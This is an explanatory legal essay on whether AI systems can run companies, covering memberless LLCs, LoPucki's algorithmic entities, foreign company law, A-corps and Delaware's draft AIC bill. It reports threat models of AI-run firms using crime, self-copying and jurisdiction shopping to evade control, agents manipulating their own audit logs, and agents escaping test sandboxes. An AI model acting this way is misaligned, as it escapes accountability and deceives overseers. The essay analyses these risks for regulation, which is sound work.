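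The four enacted laws apply to the software and probably not to the company. Bayern's argument does not require the program to be a legal person, because Attic already is one. Alexander and Caviola write that the laws do not address whether non-persons can run a corporation, and they think it might be possible to set up a company run by AI agents. The laws do block Rhee's proposal to make future AI systems legal persons so that they could serve as managers of private firms other than corporations.

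A law like Ohio's bill would come closer to preventing this. Its ban on owning property would not apply to Attic, since the company would own everything. The ban on holding corporate office is a greater threat, because a court might decide that a program whose orders bind the company is in effect its manager. Ana could answer that the program holds no office and that its outputs are only conditions in a contract. She could also rely on the internal affairs doctrine and form the company in a state without such a law.

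The enacted laws could still influence how judges read company statutes. Utah has a law against AI personhood, but it also has the uniform act's ninety-day rule, the wording most favourable to Bayern's argument. A Utah judge deciding whether an agreement can permanently set aside that rule could treat the personhood law as evidence that the legislature did not want software to have the practical equivalent of personhood. In 2019 Bayern wrote that American business law was moving rapidly towards giving software legal authority, and cited a Vermont statute that lets a blockchain govern an LLC. That claim is now harder to defend in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

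## The argument that AI-run companies could escape any one country's law

Ana could sidestep a law like Ohio's bill by forming Attic Storage LLC in another state. LoPucki argues that the same tactic works between countries, and that the program running Attic could use it after she had left. He asks what companies without a human controller would do and whether any government could stop them. Under his definition, a company is an algorithmic entity only if a program makes its decisions without human participation and the program's creator can no longer modify it.

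### Why crime would suit such companies

LoPucki predicts that algorithmic entities would "prosper first and most" in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activity, because their advantage over companies run by people is greatest there. People who launder money risk arrest, while a program doing the same work could lose only the money it spends. A storage company gains little from having nobody a court can imprison, since it still has to match its competitors' prices.

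LoPucki argues that there are things virtually any human criminal would refuse to do, and that relatives or colleagues can put pressure on them, whereas a program has no sympathy unless somebody has programmed it in. He concludes that nobody could deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, although threats might change the means it chose. That qualification matters more than he allows, because a program built to accumulate money has a reason to avoid conduct that would lead courts to confiscate it. Fines could therefore still influence such a program, even though prison could not.

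A program can also copy itself and give each copy its own company. When LoPucki wrote, Arizona charged $50 to register an LLC, and Delaware would form a corporation within an hour for $1,000. If one court revoked Attic's certificate, identical companies elsewhere would keep operating. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90 percent chance of banning algorithmic entities, and says that a program with a company in each could expect one to survive. That figure is an average, and if the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one company survived would be about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The chance would be lower if governments copied one another.

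Someone would first have to launch such a company and give up control of it. LoPucki suggests five motives: terrorism, a continuing benefit to the founder or a favored group, a lasting effect on the world (which might be charitable), curiosity, and avoiding liability. A founder avoids liability by leaving the decisions to the program. If the founder told it only to maximize profit and it later committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it, though they could bring a lesser charge of recklessness. Curiosity is also a plausible motive, since people have spent time and money on computer viruses that earned them nothing. But the prediction rests on reasoning about incentives, and LoPucki gives no example of an algorithmic entity that has committed a crime.

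### How a legal identity helps a program hide

Some crimes do not require a company. One of LoPucki's examples is ransomware, which encrypts people's files and demands payment to unlock them. A program might carry out the attack and collect the ransom in bitcoins by itself, but it would need a legal identity to spend the proceeds openly.

The program could pretend to be a human, but LoPucki thinks this would be fragile. A fake human identity is fraudulent, so it is never safe from discovery, and business contacts expect to see the same person again. A company's identity can be genuine, and nobody finds it odd when a company sends a different employee to the next meeting. Attic could hire people to open accounts, meet customers and appear in court. Its landlord would see a company name and a signature, as with any other tenant, and would have no way of knowing that a program was giving the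 orders.

Hiding behind a company is harder in public stock markets. Anyone who controls more than 5 percent of a listed American company's shares must disclose their identity and voting power. An algorithmic entity that disclosed a controlling stake but no human owners would arouse suspicion. If it used nominee shareholders who claimed to control the votes themselves, their claim would be false. LoPucki concludes that an algorithmic entity would have to commit securities fraud to control a listed company without revealing its nature.

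### Four weaknesses in company law

LoPucki argues that company law leaves humanity exposed because software can control most kinds of company in most countries, companies can easily change which law governs them, governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and governments compete to sell registrations.

LoPucki argues that software could control corporations as well as LLCs. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but he noticed that it also lets a corporation's certificate provide for management without a board. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate that gave it no board and made BA 230 LLC its manager. Delaware accepted the filing and, later, an annual report that named no director, and it still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017. This is good evidence of what a registry will accept, but a registry's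 acceptance does not bind a court.

He also surveyed the form of company most hospitable to software in each of eight jurisdictions outside the United States: Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Cayman Islands, Japan, India, China and the Ras Al Khaimah free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates. All eight required a company to have an owner, which ruled out the memberless version, but they let the owner be another company. Only the Cayman Islands and Ras Al Khaimah let a company operate without any human in an official role.

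LoPucki interprets most of the other countries' rules as requiring a human whom the state can hold accountable, but not necessarily one who makes decisions. A program could hire a nominee for the role and replace anyone who disobeyed. But he also writes that shareholders' domination of directors is "contrary to law in virtually all jurisdictions", because directors must act in what they believe to be the company's interests. He claims in his abstract that algorithms can "lawfully have exclusive control" of most forms of entity in most countries. His survey doesn't fully support this where the required human is a director, as in Germany and the UK, because the program would have exclusive control only if the director neglected a legal duty.

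Governments would also struggle to find these companies, because in 2018 probably no American state required companies to disclose their beneficial owners. LoPucki thought a federal bill on the subject had little chance of passing. Congress nevertheless enacted the Corporate Transparency Act at the start of 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting under it.

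### Choosing and changing the governing law

The internal affairs doctrine leaves a company's internal affairs to the law of the place that chartered it, meaning the place that created the company by registering it. This protects companies from conflicting demands. If Attic did business in ten states and each applied its own rules on who may manage an LLC, Attic might be unable to obey them all.

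Courts usually describe internal affairs as the relationships among a company, its directors and its shareholders, all of whom chose to take part. LoPucki objects that the chartering state's law also affects people in other countries who never agreed to it. That law determines who may form a company, what they must disclose, whether a human must share in control, and sometimes whether an injured person can recover damages from the owners.

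A company can also change its governing law without moving its operations. Suppose Delaware banned software control while Attic was registered there. Attic could form a new company in Nevada, sell it the code, the bitcoins and the customer contracts, and then dissolve. The sale might be taxable, and some contracts might be hard to transfer. Attic could instead merge into the new company, if the laws of both states allowed it. Many states also offer conversion, in which a company files papers with the new state and continues there as the same legal entity. Delaware and Nevada also let companies from outside the United States register there while continuing to exist under their home law, so a company can prepare an exit in case its home country becomes hostile.

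Some of these moves require the owners' approval, which is a problem for a company without owners. LoPucki concedes that in one of his designs, the parent corporation has no shareholders and so cannot enter any transaction that needs their consent. His solution is for the parent to own a subsidiary that does the business and can merge or sell its assets. A single memberless LLC of the kind Ana planned might be harder to move out of a state than an ordinary company, unless its operating agreement specifies how to approve a move.

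Six of the eight jurisdictions in the survey let companies move in and out by at least one method, while Japan and China did not. Some of these methods are now closed or restricted. Britain ended its system for mergers with companies in other European countries when it left the EU's single market at the end of 2020. An EU directive, which member states had to implement by January 2023, requires authorities to block cross-border conversions and mergers set up for abusive, fraudulent or criminal purposes. But a company may still be able to sell its assets to a new company abroad.

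### Why a ban in one place might fail

Governments earn money by chartering companies, and this income can be substantial for small governments. Company fees and franchise taxes made up 27 percent of Delaware's budget in 2004. LoPucki argues that this income discourages governments from restricting the charters they sell.

If Delaware banned software from controlling companies and Nevada did not, founders who wanted software control would form their companies in Nevada, and some existing companies would move there. Delaware would lose their fees but remain exposed to any harm they did, because it would ordinarily let Nevada companies do business within its borders. Nevada would collect the fees while much of the harm fell elsewhere. Other governments would face the same choice, so none would have much reason to act first. LoPucki concludes that rules against algorithmic entities could not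 work until nearly all jurisdictions had adopted them.

Many American scholars think competition for charters is healthy. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, called it the "genius of American corporate law" because it makes states responsive to investors. LoPucki answers that company law also affects people who are not investors. Bayern wrote that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked autonomous companies. LoPucki objects that Bayern did not specify what the amendment would say, and that most founders would buy what they wanted from another government.

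The loss of fees explains weak disclosure rules better than it explains why states haven't banned software control. Making every company name its owners would inconvenience all of a state's customers, including many who value secrecy, while a ban would inconvenience only the few who wanted software in charge and so might cost the state very little. LoPucki thinks states would still worry about seeming unfriendly to business. Even if most states were willing to ban such companies, founders could still form them in any state that wasn't.

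### German, Swiss and UK law

Bayern and colleagues examined whether software could run companies in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and found no legal form as flexible as the American LLC. The table gives the rules as they stood in 2017.

| Legal form | Members required | Humans required |
|---|---|---|
| German limited liability company (GmbH) | At least one at formation | At least one director |
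| Swiss stock corporation or limited liability company | At least one | At least one director or managing officer |
| Swiss foundation | None | At least three trustees |
| UK company | At least one | At least one director |
| UK limited liability partnership | At least two, which can be companies | None |

A GmbH can lose its only member, for instance by inheriting its own shares when the owner dies. German lawyers have debated the consequences since 1915. Some think that any act that would leave a company without members is void, and others that the company can continue indefinitely. The prevailing opinion is that it can exist for a transitional period before it is dissolved. One of the main arguments against permanent memberless companies is that they have nobody to make decisions, but Bayern and colleagues point out that a program could make them. The rule that directors must be human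 is harder to avoid. Critics have challenged it on constitutional grounds, but the German Constitutional Court upheld a similar rule in 2016.

Bayern and colleagues write that a GmbH's member must also be human, while LoPucki found that another company can be the member. LoPucki appears to be right, because the statute refers only to "one person or several persons" and companies commonly own GmbHs. He also found no German rule against two GmbHs owning each other, which would leave the human director as the main obstacle.

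Swiss law rules out that arrangement, because a company cannot own all of its own shares, even through a subsidiary. A Swiss board may leave daily management to a program, but according to Bayern and colleagues, Swiss courts might hold the directors liable for the program's decisions as if they had made them personally. Directors of a stock corporation who properly delegate to human managers, by contrast, are liable only for failures in choosing, instructing and monitoring them. A shareholder could agree to cover the directors' losses. The Swiss Code of Obligations also requires that someone who lives in Switzerland be able to represent the company.

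A Swiss foundation is more promising because it never has members. It is a fund that a founder dedicates to a particular purpose. Häusermann, in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, thinks a foundation could own a program and exist to carry out the program's activities, as long as the foundation was not run for profit. A storage service run for the benefit of its users could qualify, but a program that ran only for its own sake might not, since a foundation needs beneficiaries. The foundation would also have human trustees and permanent government oversight, so it could hardly escape the state's attention. Häusermann suspects there may be more demand for autonomous companies with human owners, who will want a say in them, than for ownerless ones.

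A UK company needs at least one human director. LoPucki thought a program could get around this by appointing two companies as additional directors to outvote the human. In 2015 Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors that would prevent this, but it was not yet in force in 2017. Since November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity with Companies House, the UK's company registry.

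The UK's limited liability partnership allows software more control. Two companies can be its members and agree that the partnership will act as a program directs. If both were UK companies, each would need a human director, though Ana could presumably use American LLCs instead. Bayern and colleagues also consider what would happen if both members withdrew simultaneously. No rule automatically closes a partnership without members, and the penalty for operating with fewer than two falls on a remaining member, so nobody would face it. But a creditor could ask a court to wind up the partnership, and nobody could sign its annual accounts, so the registrar might eventually strike it off. Bayern and colleagues conclude that such an arrangement is unlikely to be stable.

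### When another country must accept the company

A permissive charter has limited use unless other countries recognize it. A country might recognize a foreign company's existence, which would let the company own property and appear in court, without allowing it to trade there.

American states usually allow both once an outside company has registered, appointed a registered agent and paid a fee, and the requirements are the same whether the company comes from Nevada or Panama. LoPucki notes that states may exclude outside companies or impose stricter conditions on them, as long as they do not interfere with interstate commerce. In practice, states generally defer to the chartering state. An Illinois statute bars the state from turning a corporation away because the corporation's home state has different rules on internal affairs.

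EU member states have less freedom to refuse companies formed in other member states. In *Centros* (1999), Denmark had refused to register a branch of a UK company that planned to trade only in Denmark and would have avoided the Danish rule on minimum capital. The European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse, though member states could still take measures against fraud. By the same reasoning, a member state might struggle to turn away an AI-run company from another member state merely because the company could not have been formed under its own law.

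This right covers companies from the European Economic Area, and LoPucki thinks a 1954 treaty probably gives American companies similar treatment in Germany. UK companies have been outside the EU rule since 2021, so the company in *Centros* could no longer rely on it. Several European countries apply the real seat doctrine to companies without such protection. They may treat a company as unincorporated if its administrative center is in their territory but it is registered elsewhere. Attic could then lose the separate legal existence Ana formed it to get. A court would first have to locate the administrative center of a company with no administrators, which would be difficult if its program ran on servers in several countries.

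Some places apply part of their own company law to companies formed elsewhere but based there. California does so for certain corporations, but its rules mostly concern shareholder meetings and the election of directors. LoPucki argues that these rules would not hinder a company whose shareholders and directors, if it had any, followed a program. Japan's stricter rule bars a foreign company from trading there continuously if it has its head office in Japan or exists mainly to do business there.

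Governments can also control particular activities. The law where land is located generally governs who may own it, and many countries restrict foreign buyers. A government could therefore refuse to let Attic buy a building unless Attic named a human who controlled it, and could attach the same condition to a business license. Under the 1958 New York Convention, courts can also refuse to enforce a foreign arbitration award that conflicts with their country's public policy. Bayern and colleagues expect AI-run companies to face challenges abroad, because countries recognize each other's companies on the assumption that they are familiar with each other's forms of company and the purposes those forms serve.

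A company that was refused permission might claim that the government had violated its constitutional rights. Bayern and colleagues describe several ways a court could respond. It could give an AI-run company the same rights as any other company, or hold that companies have rights only because humans act through them, in which case an AI-run company would have none. It could also protect the company's property but deny it free speech in elections.

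### Assets, suppliers and willing humans

Attic's choice of charter would not protect property it kept in a hostile country. LoPucki accepts that governments can seize local assets and that a country can, in practice, regulate any company with assets or operations there. If Attic owned a building in Ohio and owed money to customers there, an Ohio court could order the sale of the building to pay them, wherever Attic was registered.

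Bitcoins are harder to seize, but Attic could not operate with bitcoins alone. It rents servers from providers that have offices, staff and assets, so a court could order a provider to stop serving it. The program might then have nowhere to run, even though the company still existed on paper. LoPucki answers that an intelligent program could keep copies in several countries and use encryption to avoid detection. He acknowledges that governments might succeed in regulating algorithms directly, but assumes for his article that they will not. His conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, because controlling the program would matter more than controlling the company's charter.

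Bayern objects that an AI could do all of this without an ownerless company, through one willing human or an existing company whose managers let it decide. Existing companies can already choose a lenient jurisdiction, hide their owners and move when the rules change, so most of LoPucki's evidence about company law is about companies in general. The risk particular to algorithmic entities comes from the absence of a human who can refuse an order or go to prison for following it. Having a human collaborator matters a lot if that person runs the business from the country where it does harm, but much less if the collaborator is a nominee abroad who knows nothing about the business.

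LoPucki thinks the best way to detect algorithmic entities is probably to make every company disclose its beneficial owners, a measure already proposed for detecting criminals' shell companies. An algorithmic entity would then have to report that it had none or falsely name someone, and investigators could check whether that person was really in control.

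## The argument for giving AI-run companies a legal form of their own

LoPucki looked for ways to expose AI-run companies that operate in secret. Other scholars and some Delaware officials think governments would learn more by offering these companies a legal form that requires them to identify themselves. Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay, who now runs the firm Norm Ai, described the problem in *Science* in 2023. Like Bayern, they think the LLC laws of several states would let an AI operate a company with no human in charge.

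Technical.ly's *AIs could soon run businesses*, a popular version of Gervais and Nay's argument, warns that such a company could trade in digital currencies and be hard to regulate. They nevertheless see an advantage in the legal form. An LLC has to obey the law whoever runs it, and a court can order it to pay damages or to stop what it is doing. It would also need insurance, because businesses usually expect it of the companies they deal with. An AI responsible for keeping the company insured would have a reason to learn the law and follow it.

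Insurance would do less to prevent deliberate crime, which liability policies usually exclude. Gervais and Nay also want developers to build legal compliance into the AI itself. They suggest training models on legal tasks, with lawyers grading the answers, and using separate AI systems to check whether an organization is following the law.

In July 2026 Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, argued publicly for a draft bill that would give AI-run companies their own legal form. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026), they argue that a ban would probably fail, and that AI commerce would move abroad or onto anonymous infrastructure that no court could reach. If an AI instead acts through a registered company, people it harms have someone to sue and investigators have records to examine.

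LoPucki also expects founders to go wherever the law suits them, but he concludes that nearly all governments would have to act together. Because founders can go elsewhere, there is a limit to what Delaware could achieve alone. A founder who wants secrecy can still set up an ordinary LLC and has little reason to choose a supervised form.

### Companies that humans own and AIs run

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) start from the difficulty of identifying which AI did something. They imagine a man who lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, the rest claim to have followed his instructions, and nobody can establish which one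 approved the connection.

Arbel and colleagues think the law needs to identify AIs in two ways. "Thin" identity connects each of an AI's actions to a human who was in a position to control the AI, and they compare it to the checks that banks make on their customers. "Thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from another, so that a penalty falls on the agent that caused the harm. They argue that holding humans responsible would not be enough on its own, because AIs increasingly make decisions that no human reviews.

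Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like any company, it could own property, make contracts and appear in court. AIs would run it, but the law would require identifiable humans to own it. The owners would give a managing AI a secure digital certificate, and only acts carrying that certificate would count as the A-corp's. The manager could give other AIs limited permissions. If Attic were an A-corp, its manager might let one copy of the storage program spend up to $500 a day on server space but not sell the company's building. A provider could check that an order was binding on Attic without knowing which copy had sent it.

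This would make it easier to find the humans behind Attic. But Arbel and colleagues would hold owners liable only for harm the owners could reasonably have prevented. For other harm, they rely on penalties against the company, which they expect to work even if none of the AIs running it cares about the law.

The argument for A-corps is that almost any long-term goal requires money, and an AI cannot run without computing power. An A-corp would hold both, so an order to pay damages would reduce the AI's ability to achieve its goals. The A-corp is an attempt to meet the objection, raised by Blycha and colleagues, that an AI has nothing to lose.

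For penalties to work, a shifting collection of AIs must respond to them as a unit. Arbel and colleagues argue that it would, because the managing AI would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A disloyal AI could spend the company's money or commit offenses for which the company would be penalized. Some managers would choose badly, but their A-corps would lose money to disloyal AIs and eventually fail, leaving mostly companies whose AIs worked toward consistent goals.

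Whether a company responds to liability also depends on how much money it has. Suppose it would cost Attic $20,000 to encrypt its customers' files, and leaving them unencrypted creates a 10 percent chance of a breach for which Attic would owe $300,000. The expected damages are $30,000, so a program that maximized Attic's expected wealth would pay for the encryption. But if Attic had only $100,000, it could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would fall to $10,000 and the program would leave the files unencrypted.

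The argument is weaker for an AI that can reach its goal before a court acts, or that keeps most of its wealth in Bitcoin wallets outside the company. Competition may also take years to eliminate badly run A-corps, which could do a lot of damage in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to adopt the form voluntarily, and they consider laws requiring it.

### Earlier laws for companies that run on code

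Reyes (2021) reported in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several American states had recently changed their company laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code. Wyoming's 2021 statute is the best known, and the Marshall Islands later passed a similar one. Both adapt the limited liability company (LLC) for groups whose members govern it through a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. They were meant to let a scattered group of people run a company together without conventional management.

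Delaware's draft bill would go further by letting an AI agent be a company's legally recognized manager (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The bill defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on them to pursue predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention".

Delaware has been preparing the idea since 2025, when its legislature passed a joint resolution on testing AI agents. According to Delaware News (2025), the state still needed legislation before any test could begin. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee to work on the rules, and Patibanda-Sanchez formed a separate group to look at possible company structures. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, drafted the legislation.

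### Who could form an AIC

The draft intended for the Delaware House of Representatives, dated June 2, 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can exempt participants from certain rules. For now, nobody could form an AIC outside the sandbox.

An AIC would have exactly one member, and the company-law part of the draft allows that member to be a human being or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. The sandbox part, however, accepts only entities formed under Delaware law and defines "entity" to exclude individuals. So if Ana wanted to turn her storage business into an AIC, she would have to apply through a company. She might form Attic Holdings LLC, which would apply to the sandbox and become the sole member of Attic Storage AIC.

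A committee would decide on her application, and nobody could appeal against its decision. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, who would chair it, the Attorney General, and the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court. Attic Holdings would have to describe the risks of its business and explain how it would close the business down. The committee could exempt it from particular state laws or licensing rules if the agency responsible agreed, but criminal law and consumer protection law would still apply.

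Attic Holdings would also have to swear that it had the technical and operational ability to terminate the AI agent, both at the end of the trial and earlier if the authorities suspended the company or revoked its place. That statement would be only as reliable as the company's knowledge of its own system. The draft requires a description of the emergency measures, and the committee must judge whether the plan is sufficient, but the draft does not require a test of whether the agent can be stopped.

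Each AIC would have up to 24 months to complete its test. The sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, and the Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

During that time, an AIC could test its business only with other entities. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that Quinn describes, an AI agent called Luna has chosen the stock, set the prices and hired the staff since April 2026. The shop could not take part in its present form because its customers are members of the public. Attic could store files for businesses, but it would first have to tell them that the test was temporary, that Delaware did not endorse it, and how to complain.

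The draft otherwise allows an AIC any lawful purpose except "the business of banking". Attic could therefore have a bank account but not operate as a bank. An AIC is expected to have an account, since the draft's definition of cash includes the balance of a deposit account. Few activities are prohibited by law, so what an AIC does would depend largely on the committee. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant, he conceded that it could but said he did not think any company would try.

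### What happens if the member leaves

Unlike Bayern's memberless LLC, an AIC must have a member. If it has none, it dissolves, and its operating agreement cannot change this rule. There is no ninety-day period to find a new member. The draft also gives the member no right to resign. Attic Holdings could leave by transferring its entire interest to another eligible member, but the transfer would take effect only once the new member's name was on the public certificate of formation.

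The member could also change the AI agent's abilities and training, dissolve the company at any time, and withdraw money as long as enough capital remained. If the AIC lost its agent, the member would have to run the business itself and designate a new agent within thirty days. Because the member could overrule the AI agent managing the company, an AIC would not be an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense.

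One AIC could not be the member of another, so two AICs could not own each other in the way Bayern suggested. But the draft doesn't expressly prevent an AIC from acquiring the LLC that owns it, which would leave the two companies owning each other with no human owner. The committee could forbid this as a condition of approval.

### Capital and the liability shield

Attic Holdings would have to give the AIC enough money to be "adequately capitalized". The AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its line of business. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or near-cash assets.

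The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum. Suppose it is $100,000, and Attic AIC has $250,000 in assets, including $120,000 in cash, and $160,000 in liabilities. Attic AIC has enough cash, but its assets would have to exceed the sum of its liabilities and the minimum, which is $260,000. Attic Holdings would therefore need to contribute more than $10,000. An ordinary Delaware LLC has no such requirement.

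In return, the member would get strong protection from liability. As with any LLC, the company's debts would belong to the company alone. Under the draft, while an AIC is adequately capitalized, its member would also not be liable solely because the AIC was its instrumentality or under the law of agency. This protection comes with extra conditions, but it is wider than an ordinary LLC's and would make it harder for a court to disregard the company and hold its member responsible.

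The member would lose the protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft defines "willful" to include cases where the member should have known the law prohibited the conduct. The member would also be liable if it knew, or should have known, that the AIC was doing business outside its stated purpose and allowed this to continue. Other laws could still make the member liable for its own conduct, such as negligence in choosing the agent.

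The draft does not make clear how far the member's duty to provide capital goes. The member must contribute more whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and the AIC's creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose a court orders Attic AIC to pay $2 million to a hospital whose records it lost. Read literally, the duty would require Attic Holdings to restore the AIC's capital by covering the whole debt. But the draft also provides that a member is not liable for an AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which rule prevails. Enforcing the duty in full would leave the member with very little protection from the AIC's debts, while applying the liability exemption would give creditors much less protection than the capital requirement appears to offer.

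Ana might escape the debt in either case. Attic Holdings is itself an LLC, so the hospital could ordinarily collect only what that company owned. The draft requires proof that the applicant is adequately capitalized when it applies, but does not expressly require the member to keep any money of its own after that. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), from the law firm Fasken, raises similar questions, including whether Delaware should require insurance or a guarantee from a parent company.

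### What the AI knew and what it wrote down

Many legal claims, including fraud, depend on what a person knew or intended. Under the draft, the law would therefore presume that an AI agent and its AIC know any fact the agent possesses or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

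If Attic's agent told customers their files were encrypted when its own records showed they were not, a customer would not need to prove what was going on inside the model, which is a real advantage. But the presumption about knowledge may be too broad, because a model that has learned from a large share of published writing could derive a huge number of facts. The draft does not specify what evidence would rebut it, and Fasken says it is unclear how the presumptions would work in practice. The presumptions also apply only to the agent and the AIC, so a customer suing Attic Holdings would still have to show what Attic Holdings itself knew.

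The agent would have to document every action in a signed record. Attic Holdings would have to keep these records, and the information the agent received and produced, for at least two years after leaving the sandbox, and show them to the Secretary of State's office on request. They would be more useful for reconstructing a decision than the records most human managers leave.

However, the agent writes the record of its own conduct. Fasken points to recent incidents in which AI agents manipulated records and audit logs, and asks how anyone could verify compliance if an agent can influence the evidence. Krista Griffith, a state representative on the subcommittee, told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs (*Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). The June 2 text doesn't require this review. It also omits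 the rule Fasken describes, under which developers must encode limits into the agent and have it check its actions against them. The committee could add either requirement as a condition of entry.

### Who is behind the member

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez present the AIC as a way to make AI conduct traceable. The draft would let people trace an action to a company. Attic's name would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase, its certificate would name its member, and it would give customers the member's contact details before dealing with them.

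But the certificate would list only "Attic Holdings LLC", and Ana's name need not appear on Attic Holdings' own certificate either. A member has to appoint a human representative who can receive messages on its behalf. That representative could be Ana, or an employee or lawyer with no stake in the business.

The AIC's registered agent would have a larger role than usual. It would hold the representative's name and contact details, which the company would have to update within five days of any change, and it would pass legal papers on to both the company and the representative. It would need a staffed office in Delaware and more than fifty clients that were not AICs. It would also have to follow any rules the Secretary of State made for verifying its contacts' identities. These rules would make it harder to set up a registered agent just to serve one suspicious company, but they concern the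 people who receive messages rather than those who own the member.

The sandbox application comes closest to requiring the owner's name. It includes legal names and contact details, and any criminal convictions and civil judgments against the applicant and its "key personnel". An owner who plays no part in the business might not count as key personnel. The committee may request any other information it thinks necessary, so it could ask who owns Attic Holdings, but the draft does not expressly require it to.

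Even if the committee asked, the answer could become outdated. The draft regulates transfers of the member's interest in the AIC. If Ana sold Attic Holdings itself, the AIC would keep the same member and certificate. The committee would learn of the sale only if it had made reporting such changes a condition of approval.

The public would not see applicants' records, because the draft exempts them from Delaware's freedom of information law. Officials could share them with other state agencies, federal agencies and foreign regulators, and a grand jury could subpoena them. The committee would publish a final report on the trial. This arrangement could serve law enforcement reasonably well, but a person harmed by an AIC would have to sue to find out who was behind its member.

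Arbel and colleagues would legally require an A-corp to have human owners, whereas the Delaware draft would let an entity fill that role for an AIC. Amending the draft to require every applicant to name its beneficial owners, and to report changes, would remove most of this difference.

### The dispute over the bill

Critics have focused on the liability shield and whether anyone needs the new form. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that it "seems like a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Andon Market, which opened without a special statute, gives his first point some support. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the aim was not to shield anyone from liability but to define who is liable when something goes wrong. The draft does this, in most cases by making the AIC liable,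 but the AIC's ability to pay depends on a minimum capital that nobody has yet set.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the *Financial Times* that Delaware might be trying to give businesses legal certainty. He still expected "an overly generous liability shield" without a well-developed justification, TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, told Delaware Public Media that the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models. That seems likely if the minimum capital is low, because a company with few assets has little to lose in a lawsuit and so less reason to pay for precautions such as encryption.

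Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that the state had no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might do, and that nobody could tell from the proposal which applicants the committee would admit. State Senator Stephanie Hansen was also hesitant after reports that AI agents had escaped from test environments and, in July 2026, hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

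Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, answered that those agents had escaped from technical sandboxes (sealed computing environments), whereas Delaware was proposing a legal one. He compared the two to a firewall and a fire code, and said that nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. The distinction is correct, but the legal sandbox also relies on technical control. Officials can suspend an AIC's authorization in an afternoon, but they still depend on its member to stop the agent. A background paper by Norm Ai executives, obtained by WHYY, acknowledges that the behavior of AI agents "may not be fully predictable".

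Supporters think Delaware has more to lose by waiting. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, said it would be irresponsible for the leading state for company formation to ignore the idea. Griffith emphasized the bill's protections, including its ban on dealing with the general public, and described it as a controlled trial rather than a permanent change to Delaware law.

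Patibanda-Sanchez has indicated that income from AICs is also part of the reason for the proposal. Fasken reports that company fees and taxes bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that Texas and Nevada have been attracting companies away from it. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year during the trial, so even 10,000 of them would bring in $10 million, about half a percent of the current total. The financial motive makes sense only if the state expects the form to become permanent and popular, which gives the state some reason to judge the trial a success.

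On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the main investigative committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, with concerns that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which companies help write rules and then use them to keep competitors out. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that he asked for documents by November 9, going back to January 2025 and including officials' conversations with AI chatbots.

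Comer's concern about capture has some basis in how the proposal came about. Norm Ai, which sells AI legal services, leads the partnership that is developing the rules for industry participation, and its chief executive, Nay, promoted the AIC jointly with the official who would chair the committee. Patibanda-Sanchez's department declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying the firm, but Delaware Public Media later found a $10,000 consulting payment in September. The sum is small, and Nay does not sit on the subcommittee. Richards, Layton & Finger said practicing lawyers have always helped develop Delaware's company statutes.

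Meyer dismissed the letter as election politics because it arrived about a week before the midterm elections, and said the state would wait a few days and then "do what's right". The Democrats won a majority in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Comer will presumably lose his position as chair in January 2027. The scrutiny may continue, because Lau and colleagues also report that incoming Democratic chairs have promised to investigate AI companies.

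At the end of October, Griffith said the full AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or lawmakers. Quinn reported on November 19 that nobody had introduced it. The legislature does not return until January 2027, and because the bill would impose a tax, passing it would take the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

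## Whether an AI-run company can get and keep a bank account

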